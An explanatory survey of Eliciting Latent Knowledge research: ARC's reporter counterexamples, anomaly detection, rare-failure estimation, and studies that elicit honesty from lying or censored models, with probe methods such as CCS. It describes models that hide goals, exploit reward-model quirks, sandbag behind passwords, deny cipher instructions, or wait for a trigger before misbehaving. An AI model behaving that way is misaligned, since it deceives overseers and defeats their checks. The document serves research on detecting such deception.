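The predictor computes variables about the diamond before it computes the forecast footage. The direct translator reads those variables, whereas the human simulator needs the footage. Developers could let the reporter choose which activations to read and penalise it for all the computation used to produce them. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

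Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "No" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens. The simulator can't do so until the predictor has computed that the screen rips, because only then is it clear that a viewer will notice the theft. The translator therefore gets the smaller penalty, as intended.

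Now suppose a more careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond and leave no clue, whatever happens. The robber will then take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft.

| How far the predictor has got | What people will believe | Where the diamond ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tampering | Still open | Still open |
| After the tampering, before any theft | The diamond is safe | Still open |
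| After the theft | The diamond is safe | With the robber |

A reporter penalised for each step of computation does best by stopping as soon as it has an answer. The breaker imagines one that stops when it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be in the room *or* people will believe it is. This reporter stops at the second row and answers "Yes", while an honest one has to go on to the third. In the training scenes, belief and truth always agree, so the shortcut never gives a wrong answer there, and the penalty favours it if it ever saves computation.

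### Other predictors and other scenes

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If developers connect it to another predictor, in which those variables mean something else, its answers become meaningless. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, so it still gives plausible answers with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with.

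A bad reporter could get around this by containing a description of one specific predictor. It simulates a human when paired with that predictor and outputs nonsense otherwise, so it works with exactly one predictor and gets the smallest possible penalty. A complexity penalty would increase with the length of the description, but even an enormous predictor can have a short one. For example, a simulation of physics might track a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

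The last penalty is for inconsistency between scenes, such as reporting tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is hidden. A simulator that handles each scene separately does nothing to keep its answers consistent. If developers compare randomly chosen sets of scenes, the simulator might have to account for so many combinations that answering honestly would take less computation. Some methods of training probes also rely on consistency.

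Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter could still cheat by working out what people would find consistent. They argue that consistency checks alone can't expose every false story, because people also need assumptions to establish the truth, such as that simple models which have worked in the past will keep working. The work needed to satisfy people's checks depends mostly on the human model, so with a big enough predictor, cheating might again take less work than translation. They call this argument "very far from watertight", and it is the weakest of their counterexamples.

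To defeat all five penalties at once, the breaker needs a predictor that is enormous but simple to describe, human reasoning that takes little compute to simulate, a belief that is settled before the truth, and an easy way to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues don't show that this combination is likely. They had first thought the core of the problem would be finding any penalty that favored the translator. After this work, they were no longer sure the difficulty was fundamental rather than a series of technical problems.

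### The prize contest

In January 2022, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample so far, so that the breaker would have to assume something new to defeat it. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC was pleased with the quality, but found that most entrants had explored approaches it had already considered.

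The largest group of prizewinners wanted to reward reporters whose answers were useful to another AI, for instance in guessing the predictor's activations. *ELK contest submission* (Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, 2022) has the model make its predictions from what the reporter passes on, so a human simulator would throw away information that the model needs. ARC first replied that a reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants proposed stripping out the phrasing and requiring consistent answers. ARC then pointed out that a reporter could use details that nothing else depends on, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Developers could avoid questions about the moon, but wherever tampering is possible, the footage leaves many facts open, including whether tampering has taken place. The reporter could therefore use even its answer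 about tampering as part of the code.

Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly, so developers could penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. For example, a robber might raise a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and a viewer doesn't see it happen. The direct translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "No" to "Yes". But the predictor's state may not change smoothly with the world. If it stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" changes its state only slightly but reverses the meaning.

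Several others suggested training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and updating the reporter a little each time. Direct translation may be the simplest option for a weak predictor, and after that, a small update might always be easier than switching to simulation. ARC saw this as an example of a common hope among machine-learning researchers that systems which start out honest will stay honest. Its counterexample was a predictor that learns an entirely new way of forecasting, as when someone who has tracked individual cells in the Game of Life starts also tracking moving patterns. The existing translator doesn't work for the new method, and adding a simulator for it may be easier than learning a second translation. The reporter would then answer honestly or not depending on how the predictor stores each fact.

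Some entrants proposed recognising the simulator by its resemblance to other models of human behaviour, and received only honourable mentions. ARC replied that training might produce a simulator too scrambled to recognise this way. Cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would.

In most of these replies, the breaker assumes that the reporter will find whatever trick minimises the new loss. This assumption is pessimistic, and real training may never produce a reporter that sends coded messages about the moon. But entrants in the contest had to argue that training couldn't produce such a reporter, and nobody's argument held up.

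### Explaining the model instead of questioning it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next looked for ways to explain a model's behaviour mathematically without translating its concepts into ours. ARC described its paper on the "presumption of independence" as central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that, when making an estimate without a proof, we should treat quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

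Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares two ways to estimate an average in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). In his example, each whole number up to 2<sup>30</sup> scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to +40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the rest are similar and estimates the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. Winer's alternative presumes that the scores balance out and are unrelated to one another, so we learn nothing about the others from the 1,000 we checked. It estimates the average at 40/2<sup>30</sup>, which is almost zero. If the presumption is wrong, someone has to find the pattern behind the error and include it in the estimate.

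ARC wants methods that never assume untested behaviour will resemble tested behaviour, because a deceptive model may behave well on every test but differently elsewhere.

One use for such explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output that a model produced for an unusual reason. The SmartVault's predictor normally forecasts a diamond on camera because there will be a diamond in the room. If the explanation for its usual forecasts doesn't account for a new one, the new one has a different cause, perhaps a fake diamond. The owner could then reject the plan without needing a reporter or knowing the cause.

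An unusual reason can also be harmless, and one ARC researcher counted the resulting false alarms among the most serious objections to the idea. Winer reports that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that by June 2026 it was "mostly on the back burner".

### Tampered measurements

Experiments on a simpler version of the problem began in 2023, when researchers at Redwood Research published *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four sets of text examples, each of which describes a situation and gives several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements correspond to the vault's cameras. Sometimes they are all positive because the outcome occurred, and sometimes because something interfered with them. A detection method has to tell these cases apart using a language model that predicts the measurements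 accurately. The researchers know whether the outcome occurred in each example, so they can score the method. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left plenty of room for improvement.

The benchmark directly tests whether a method detects what happened or only what the sensors show. It is a weaker test of ontology mismatch, because language models learn from human text and the examples describe events that people understand.

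That December, the follow-up post *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* connected the benchmark to the broader problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker supervisor. EleutherAI also worked on anomaly detection and published a research update in August 2024.

### Estimating the odds of a rare failure

ARC's other use for explanations is to estimate how often a model will do something disastrous that it has never done in testing. Suppose developers can afford 10,000 test runs and the true rate of disaster is 1 in 100,000. About 90% of the time they will see no disaster at all, so they can't distinguish this model from one with a rate of 1 in a trillion. ARC's post *Low probability estimation in language models* defines the task as estimating

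Pr<sub>*x*∼*D*</sub>[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1]

where *M* is the model, *D* is the distribution from which the inputs *x* come, and *C* is a check that returns 1 if the output has the property in question. A rare failure can become common when conditions change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two kinds of method on small language models with one to four layers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, then adjusts the estimate because those inputs were sampled more often than they would normally occur. Activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's ideas, fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and uses it to estimate the probability of outputs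 too rare to observe. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and then, with ARC's support, wrote a series of critical posts titled *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. In *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, he called Wu and Hilton's paper a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method inspired by ARC's ideas performed worse than the baseline, but he did not consider the result conclusive.

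Matolcsi also doubted that the task was possible at the scale ARC needs. Suppose ChatGPT is given ten random words from the dictionary, and someone wants to estimate how likely it is to write at least 100 words and end with a threat to kill the reader. There are so many improbable routes to that ending that Matolcsi could not see how anyone would add them up. Real prompts are also difficult because their properties may be correlated. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt has three rare properties, and each occurs in 2 prompts out of 10,000, multiplying the probabilities gives 8 in a trillion. But the properties may tend to occur together, depending on who writes the prompts, and analyzing the model alone may not reveal this.

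A scheming model could also wait for a signal that testers can't produce. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number, which nobody yet knows how to factor. Any test distribution developers write today will give the correct factors a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability that the model misbehaves would be too small to act on.

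ARC usually answered such worries by saying that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own. Matolcsi never worked out what this meant in general. In the clearest case, a scheming model has some estimate of how likely its signal is to appear, and developers want to extract that estimate. But extracting a belief that a model is hiding is itself the ELK problem, and Matolcsi did not see how low-probability estimation would help solve it.

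ARC researchers replied under the series' opening post, which was about finding explanations in general. One agreed that tiny estimates might get "lost in the noise", and later accepted that any realistic application would have to deal with facts about the outside world. In 2026, a commenter who had returned to ARC made a stronger claim, saying that ARC now expects to explain everything that happens within a purely computational system and to learn from data only facts about where the inputs come from. It should be possible, for example, to calculate how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances against a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. This stronger claim makes ARC's position easier to test, but it doesn't solve the problem of the unknown prime factors.

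### The programme in 2026

In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls finding ELK sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models. By the time of the visit, ARC had organised its work around the matching sampling principle, which is more concrete. This is the conjecture that, for any type of neural network, there is a way to estimate the network's average behaviour from its internal numbers that does at least as well as running it on sampled inputs with the same computing power. The conjecture covers random networks, which have had no training.

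The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has methods that beat sampling for wide networks of a simple type, but AIcrowd notes that they break down as networks get deeper. AIcrowd hosts a contest to improve the methods, for which ARC promises at least $100,000 in prizes in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Trained networks are much harder. The trained models in *AlgZoo*, which ARC offers as difficult test cases, have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while the largest AI models have trillions.

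The scrambled simulator has also become a problem for ARC itself. If training could hide a model's workings as thoroughly as cryptographers can hide a program's, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. Winer says ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each new structure as it forms. It would use those records to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour, then train the model to lower that estimate.

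Christiano returned in 2026 to run ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the phenomenon. He thinks the first is very likely to be true and the second is less likely than not. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI that is broadly better than people makes its work obsolete. If the approach will fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding that out within 6 to 12 months.

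Success would still leave part of the original problem unsolved. A reply from ARC under the same post explains that its methods would never output "the model is trying to take over". Developers would instead ask how likely an investigation was to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate would jump when a takeover attempt began, unless the model could ensure that no investigation ever found anything. To cover that case, ARC would need a way to ask about the causes of what people observe, such as whether there is a real diamond behind the picture.

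## Prompting and training a model to answer honestly

ARC's programme may never produce a usable tool, and some current models already give answers that contradict their latent knowledge. A simpler approach is to change how the questions are asked, or to train the model further to answer honestly. Nobody has an argument that this would work in the worst case, but researchers can measure how well it works on real models.

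### Keeping the answers out of the training

Suppose a developer suspects that a model lies about its goals. The developer writes a thousand questions about those goals, adds the true answers, and trains the model on them. The model will probably then answer such questions correctly, but the developer had to know the model's goals already to write the true answers, and so didn't need an honest model to learn them.

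Wang and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments on the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, therefore ruled out any labels or demonstrations that depend on understanding the situation in which the model lies. For example, the method can't use the right answers if the test uses multiple-choice questions, or the key if it uses a secret code. Developers may still train the model on honest behaviour in unrelated situations, to see whether the honesty carries over.

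The rule also helps show what information the model already had. If a method gets more true answers from a model without supplying any of the facts, the model must have had them beforehand.

### Five settings in which Claude lies

The researchers built five cases in which a model says something false and there is good evidence that it knows the truth. Two use Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it, and three use test models, which researchers train to hide or misreport something.

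In the Harm Pressure test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions from a user with an obviously harmful aim, such as stealing a neighbour's WiFi password. Claude often refuses these questions, so the researchers began its answer with an opening bracket, which in effect forced it to pick a letter. They kept only questions that Claude got right when they asked neutrally and wrong when the user meant harm. This selection provides good evidence that Claude knew the answers, but it also means that Claude's honesty score on this test starts at zero.

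The MASK setting takes its questions from Ren and colleagues' benchmark. The instructions give Claude Sonnet 3.7 a reason to lie, for example by casting it as a campaign worker who has to win over voters. The researchers checked what it believed by asking again without the pressure to lie.

For Secret Side Constraint, researchers trained Claude to follow an extra instruction written in a simple cipher, with each letter shifted 19 places, and to deny that the instruction existed. When one coded instruction was to arrange its answer as scrolling updates, Claude wrote a list of timestamped news flashes. It also obeyed coded instructions it had not seen in training, so it could evidently read the cipher.

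The fourth setting reuses an older test model with a hidden goal, based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers trained it on invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The developers trained the model to exploit 47 of these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. It then also exploited the other five, which they had held back from this training. The test questions ask about the model's goals. It is hard to be sure how well a model knows its own goals, but the developers could get this one to write text suggesting that it knew them, for instance by writing the start of its answer.

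Password Lock is the weakest example of lying among the five. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve mathematics problems like a stronger model when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a weaker model's solutions when it doesn't. They count a wrong answer as a lie if the model usually gets that problem right with the password. But without the password, the model may believe its wrong answer, be confused, or have no settled belief.

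Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the model can tell when its solutions are wrong. When they quoted solutions back to it, still without the password, it rated a false solution as more suspect than a true one about 87% of the time. They also let the model continue the conversation, starting with the user's next message. It admitted a mistake after 77% of its wrong solutions but also after 40% of its correct ones, so an admission is only weak evidence that a solution is wrong.

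Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reviewed the evidence behind many such test models for the UK's AI Security Institute. They think most password-locked models may be giving wrong answers by reflex, with no sense of saying anything false, but they call the evidence for the hidden-goal model's beliefs some of the strongest in the field. They also checked the answer key for Harm Pressure with an automated checker, which flagged 15 questions as possibly having more than one right answer and marked one answer as wrong, though they disagreed with the checker about that answer.

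### From 27% to 65%

The most successful training used examples of a model admitting to deception or to harmful instructions. The researchers generated about 10,000 sets of instructions that called for deception. In one, the model is a car-repair adviser who must play down dangerous faults. In half the training examples, a user asks whether the model has any harmful instructions, and it admits that it does. In the other half, the model has already deceived the user, for example by telling a driver not to worry about grinding brakes. The user asks whether that was honest, and the model says it wasn't.

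The models answered honestly 27% of the time before this training and 52% afterwards, averaged over the five settings. Adding a prompt that put the model in an "honest-only" mode raised the figure to 65%. The researchers picked these questions because models lie about them, so the percentages are useful for comparing methods but don't estimate how often Claude lies to its users.

The combination reached roughly 80% or more on Harm Pressure, MASK and Secret Side Constraint, although some training examples closely resemble MASK. On Password Lock it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. The hidden goal was the hardest test, and the model answered honestly 36% of the time after honesty training and 10% with prompting. Some confessions were still very specific. In one, the model listed its habits of recommending chocolate in recipes and giving countries' populations unnecessarily.

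Any further training might have made the test models forget how to lie, so the researchers also trained them on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text for comparison. Honesty training had a clearly larger effect.

More elaborate methods did worse. Adding an "honesty" direction to the model's activations, calculated from the difference between a confession and a denial, helped, but less than training. Adding random noise to the activations was meant to disrupt lying, much as some drugs make it harder for people to keep up a lie. The noise worked very well on Password Lock but generally failed elsewhere, which fits the suspicion that Password Lock involves a fragile habit more than a lie.

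The researchers also tried to train a separate honest persona without changing the ordinary assistant. The two personas kept influencing each other. The honest one still lied at times, and training it made the ordinary assistant more honest. Probes gave poor early results, so the researchers dropped them.

Asking several times worked surprisingly well. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one of four is honest is about 34% (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>). In every setting except Secret Side Constraint, sampling four answers to a good honesty prompt was more likely to produce an honest answer than sampling one from the fine-tuned model. This is useful only if the developer can tell which answer is honest. That may be possible for a hidden goal, because a confession gives the developer something specific to investigate.

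### Models that censor for real

The models in three of these settings lie because researchers trained them to. Lies trained in this way may be crude and easy to disrupt, so a method that works on them might fail on a model that became dishonest some other way. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using models from Chinese companies, which train them to censor political topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. They often refuse to answer or give false answers, but they sometimes answer truthfully, which shows that they contain the knowledge.

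The test has 90 questions on 12 topics. To list the facts for each question, the researchers took 20 answers from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, kept the facts that appeared at least three times, and had another model check them. They then asked each censored model every question ten times. The table gives the share of facts that each model stated correctly more often than it contradicted.

| Model | Plain question | Document to complete | Sixteen examples first | Honesty training |
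|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.1% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% | 60.9% | 49.7% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% | not tried |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% | not tried |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% | not tried |

GPT-4.1 mini itself scored 97.8%.

In the "document to complete" method, the researchers replace the usual chat format with an unfinished text for the model to continue. In it, a "Chinese AI" refuses a question, a commentator says that a more objective AI would have answered differently, and the text ends with "Unbiased AI:". The next method puts 16 general-knowledge questions, with the model's own correct answers, before the sensitive question. The last method trains the model to be honest, much as Wang and colleagues did, using training data that contains nothing about China.

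Telling a model to be completely honest did much less. It raised Qwen3-32B to 76.1%, and a slightly different version of the instruction barely changed the smaller Qwen model's results. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, which had worked on some test models, made results worse.

No method removed every falsehood. When the prompt began with 16 examples, 20.7% of Qwen3-32B's individual answers still contradicted at least one known fact, down from 36.6%. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini. When DeepSeek-R1 completed the document, 5.6% of its answers contradicted at least one known fact, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

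Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of these methods work by making it harder for the model to hide things, rather than by making it more inclined to be honest. Sixteen random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also helped, as did training on ordinary instructions. An auditor may not care why the truth came out, but these methods could stop working on a model that had learned to conceal things more robustly.

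These results also can't show whether the model is a direct translator or a human simulator. The model completes the document by predicting what an unbiased AI would write, and the researchers score its answers against another model's account of the facts. On Tiananmen Square, a good prediction of what well-informed people would say is also the truth. The prediction would differ from the truth only on something that no well-informed person knew.

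### Rewarding a confession separately

In ordinary training, a model that admits it cut a corner may score lower than one that hides it. In late 2025, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove this penalty by giving GPT-5 Thinking a separate place to admit faults. In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model first answers a request and then receives a second prompt asking for a confession. The model has to list everything the answer was supposed to do, say how far the answer succeeded, and mention anything the model was unsure about. The reward for the confession depends only on how complete and accurate it is, so admitting a fault does not lower the model's score.

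ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that OpenAI trained confessions on a quarter of the examples, kept these apart from the examples that rewarded good answers, and used a separate language model as the judge.

OpenAI then ran 12 tests designed to make the model misbehave. In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the times it misbehaved. Five tests checked for hallucinations, where a model makes up facts. On average, the model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of cases, it confessed to hallucinations that hadn't happened, so roughly one confession in five was false.

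According to the ML Safety Newsletter, every missed confession the researchers observed came from confusion rather than deliberate concealment. A small replication by abhishuoza, an independent researcher, suggests the same. The researcher asked Qwen3-8B for a paragraph whose sentences had to contain exactly 12 or 18 words, with the word count in brackets after each. The model usually wrote the requested number regardless of the sentence's actual length. Its confessions became more honest over 100 steps of training. When the researcher made untrained models of various sizes number every word before confessing, most false confessions disappeared, which suggests that those models hadn't noticed their mistakes.

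The training still worked when the model was under pressure to look good, but a direct order to claim full compliance reduced the share of honest confessions to about 3%.

The human-simulator worry applies fully here, because OpenAI's judge is given only the request, the answer and the confession, and can't penalise the model for leaving out something the judge can't discover. OpenAI's researchers rely on honesty being the "path of least resistance", much like the hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will become a direct translator. The replication can't test this, because a program counted the words without error.

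### A second persona that reviews the first

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, had more success with an honest persona than Wang and colleagues did. They put the persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers a user, then switches on, and the persona writes a review of the answer that ends with a pass or a fail. Because the adapter is off during normal use, developers can make the persona as suspicious as they like without changing what users see.

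To produce training examples, an outside model wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one designed to cause a particular fault, such as flattering the user. The model being trained answered each task under both sets. The outside model then wrote the reviews, with access to the instructions used for each answer.

The main test used a public copy of Anthropic's hidden-goal model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Half the answers exploited one of the invented quirks, and the other half exploited none.

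| Reviewer | Exploits caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test model without the persona | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The test model with the persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues summarise this as 96% accuracy against almost 0%, but the first figure is an average and the second is a catch rate. The fair comparison is 96% with 50%, or with 72% for an outsider who didn't know about the quirks. The outsider's score also shows that many of the exploits looked odd to any reader. Still, the persona caught far more, and its reviews often named the quirk involved. A version whose persona training included no examples of this kind of misbehaviour did equally well. The researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four ways of prompting it.

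The persona was poor at spotting made-up statistics unless the researchers trained it specifically on them. They suggest that a model may not detect that it is inventing a number, in which case it can't report doing so.

Their reviewer knew about both sets of instructions because they took the human-simulator worry seriously. But the persona could still learn to simulate that better-informed reviewer, which is the breaker's usual objection to better labels.

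Dietz and colleagues also tried to measure the problem. They swapped the instructions shown with a model's answers, so that answers written under the biased instructions appeared under the neutral ones and vice versa. When Google's Gemma reviewed its own answers, the swap lowered its accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. They then trained Gemma on answers by another model, Qwen. Gemma had no inside knowledge of why Qwen gave those answers, so it had to rely on surface cues, and the swap lowered its accuracy by 4.5 points. They attribute the remaining 4.7 points to self-knowledge. This estimate is rough, since Gemma may use surface cues differently on another model's writing. If it is about right, the persona acted partly as a translator, drawing on self-knowledge, and partly as a simulator, relying on surface cues.

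Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training, and four of its answers were false confessions, including one that it had a hidden objective. A vague confession from a model built on Llama is therefore weak evidence. A confession that names the particular quirk is much better evidence, because a model that had never learned about the quirks would be unlikely to guess it.

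### Telling the model how good its judge is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* assumes that the feedback will be flawed, and labels the flaws by attaching a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, developers give the model a description of a better evaluator than any used in training, and hope that it behaves as that evaluator would want.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on political writing with four different slants, each labelled correctly. They then asked for writing under a new label, "UNBIASED". The model treated opposing sides even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit. But the original model, before any of this training, scored 82.0%, so the labels undid a little less than half of the damage that the slanted texts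 had caused. (The original model also refused more often.)

The second experiment tested flattery. A model checked a user's one-digit sums, and the label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility", from 33% to 100%. The more suggestible the evaluator, the more reward the model got for agreeing with a wrong answer. At a label of 0%, which never appeared in training, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed.

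This second test is easier than it looks. Correctly rejecting a wrong sum always earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the label. When the label was below about 67%, honesty already earned more points. The model only had to extend a pattern it had seen, whereas the SmartVault's owner has no examples in which a judge detects the cleverest thefts.

The method openly trains an evaluation simulator and then asks it to simulate an evaluator who can't be fooled. If the model takes that description literally, simulating the evaluator means telling the truth. But it might instead treat "ideal evaluator" as a label that fallible people give their own judgments, and produce the answers those people expect. The researchers expect the model to take the description literally to some extent, because it has to learn about the evaluator from whatever information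 is available, but they are uncertain.

### Choosing a method and noticing when it fails

If an auditor can check a model's confessions, the easiest approach is to ask many times, using several honesty prompts, and follow up anything specific. False confessions then take some time to rule out but do little harm. Honesty training is worth adding if the auditor can modify a copy of the model, especially when looking for hidden goals, where prompts alone did badly. Developers who want a check on every answer in everyday use could train the model to confess, or add a reviewing persona if they don't want to alter the model itself.

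None of these methods is reliable enough to trust when nobody can check the model's confession. With Wang and colleagues' best method, more than a third of the answers were still dishonest, and the models tested are several generations old.

Some failures are detectable. A model may confess to anything, which control questions can reveal. For example, Cooney and colleagues ask a model that secretly assumes the user's gender whether it also knows their hair colour. Results may also vary from one training run to the next, as they did with the sums. If unrelated training brings out as much truth as honesty training does, the honesty training is probably just breaking a weak habit of concealment.

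A model that stops confessing is harder to interpret. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of test models with 14 hidden behaviours, shows that training a model not to confess makes it confess less often, even when asked new questions. Developers who use a model's confessions to decide which behaviour to punish risk accidentally training it not to confess. This has probably happened if confessions become rarer while other checks find as much misbehaviour as before.

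A human simulator would show none of these signs, since its confessions would be accurate as far as anyone could check. Developers could look for one by withholding some evidence, such as a log of what the model did, from the judge that rewards the confessions, and giving that evidence to a second team. If the model confesses to what the judge could have found but leaves out what only the log shows, it has learned to predict what the judge would find.

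## Reading a model's beliefs from its activations

A judge can reward a confession only for what the judge can check. Researchers who read a model's activations don't need a confession, and they can compare what they find with the model's output. But it is hard to tell which pattern in the activations is the model's belief and which only correlates with it.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher has a few thousand statements and knows which are true. The researcher runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token (a word or part of a word). Each statement now comes with a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

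*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*a* + *b*)</sup>)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. If a model had only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe had weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, the total would be 2.5, which gives a probability of about 0.92. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the probabilities match the labels, and leaves the model unchanged.

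A calculation this simple can't do much reasoning, so if it separates true statements from false ones, the model had probably already done most of the reasoning needed to tell them apart.

Nobody has labels for the questions that matter most. One way around this problem is easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training on easy questions with known answers and hoping the result also works on hard ones. The other is unsupervised elicitation, which uses no known answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note that both approaches have improved accuracy on many standard tests. For example, probes trained on simple statements have also worked on harder multiple-choice questions.

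### Contrast-Consistent Search

In 2022, Burns and colleagues published the best-known unsupervised method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It turns each question into two statements, one completed with "yes" and the other with "no". The researcher doesn't know which is true, but does know that exactly one of them is. A probe that tracks truth should therefore give one statement a high probability and the other a low one. CCS trains the probe to minimise

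[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

where each *p* is the probe's probability that the statement with that ending is true. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is there because a probe could satisfy the first by answering 0.5 to everything.

| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
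| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A probe could also reach a loss of zero by giving 1 to every statement that ends in "yes" and 0 to every one that ends in "no", regardless of which are true. To prevent this, researchers first subtract the "yes" group's average activations from those of each "yes" statement, and do the same for the "no" group. This removes most of the difference that comes from the word itself.

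CCS did better than asking the model directly on ten varied sets of language tasks. But a probe can satisfy the formula by tracking any property that one statement in each pair has and the other lacks, not just truth. Suppose each prompt includes a character who gives an opinion. A probe that tracks whether the character agrees with a statement might give 0.95 and 0.05, as in the last row of the table. Its loss would be lower than that of a truth-tracking probe that was slightly less confident, as in the first row. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS could in practice find a probe that tracked a character's opinion, or irrelevant words that the researchers had added to the text.

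Christiano and colleagues warned of this confusion in 2021. Nothing in CCS favors what the model believes over what the model expects a person to believe.

Swapping the two probabilities also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In their tests, Canavan and colleagues chose whichever end scored better against the correct answers. This is common, but it gives the method a small advantage it wouldn't have in real use.

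Testing such methods requires a model whose answers differ from its latent knowledge. Mallen and colleagues introduced "quirky" models that meet this need in 2024. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as fine-tuned to give wrong answers while still holding the right ones. A probe passes if it recovers the right answer when the model gives the wrong one.

Internal Coherence Maximization, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for labels instead of a pattern in the activations. It tries to mark every example true or false so that the labels are logically consistent and each can be predicted from the others. To test how predictable a label is, researchers show the model the other examples with their labels and measure how confidently it predicts the missing label. For small training sets, fine-tuning on the resulting labels worked as well as fine-tuning on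 the correct ones. But this method has a similar gap, because if the examples were political statements, labels for "left-wing" and "right-wing" might be just as easy to predict from one another as labels for "true" and "false".

### Three ways that real data differ from test data

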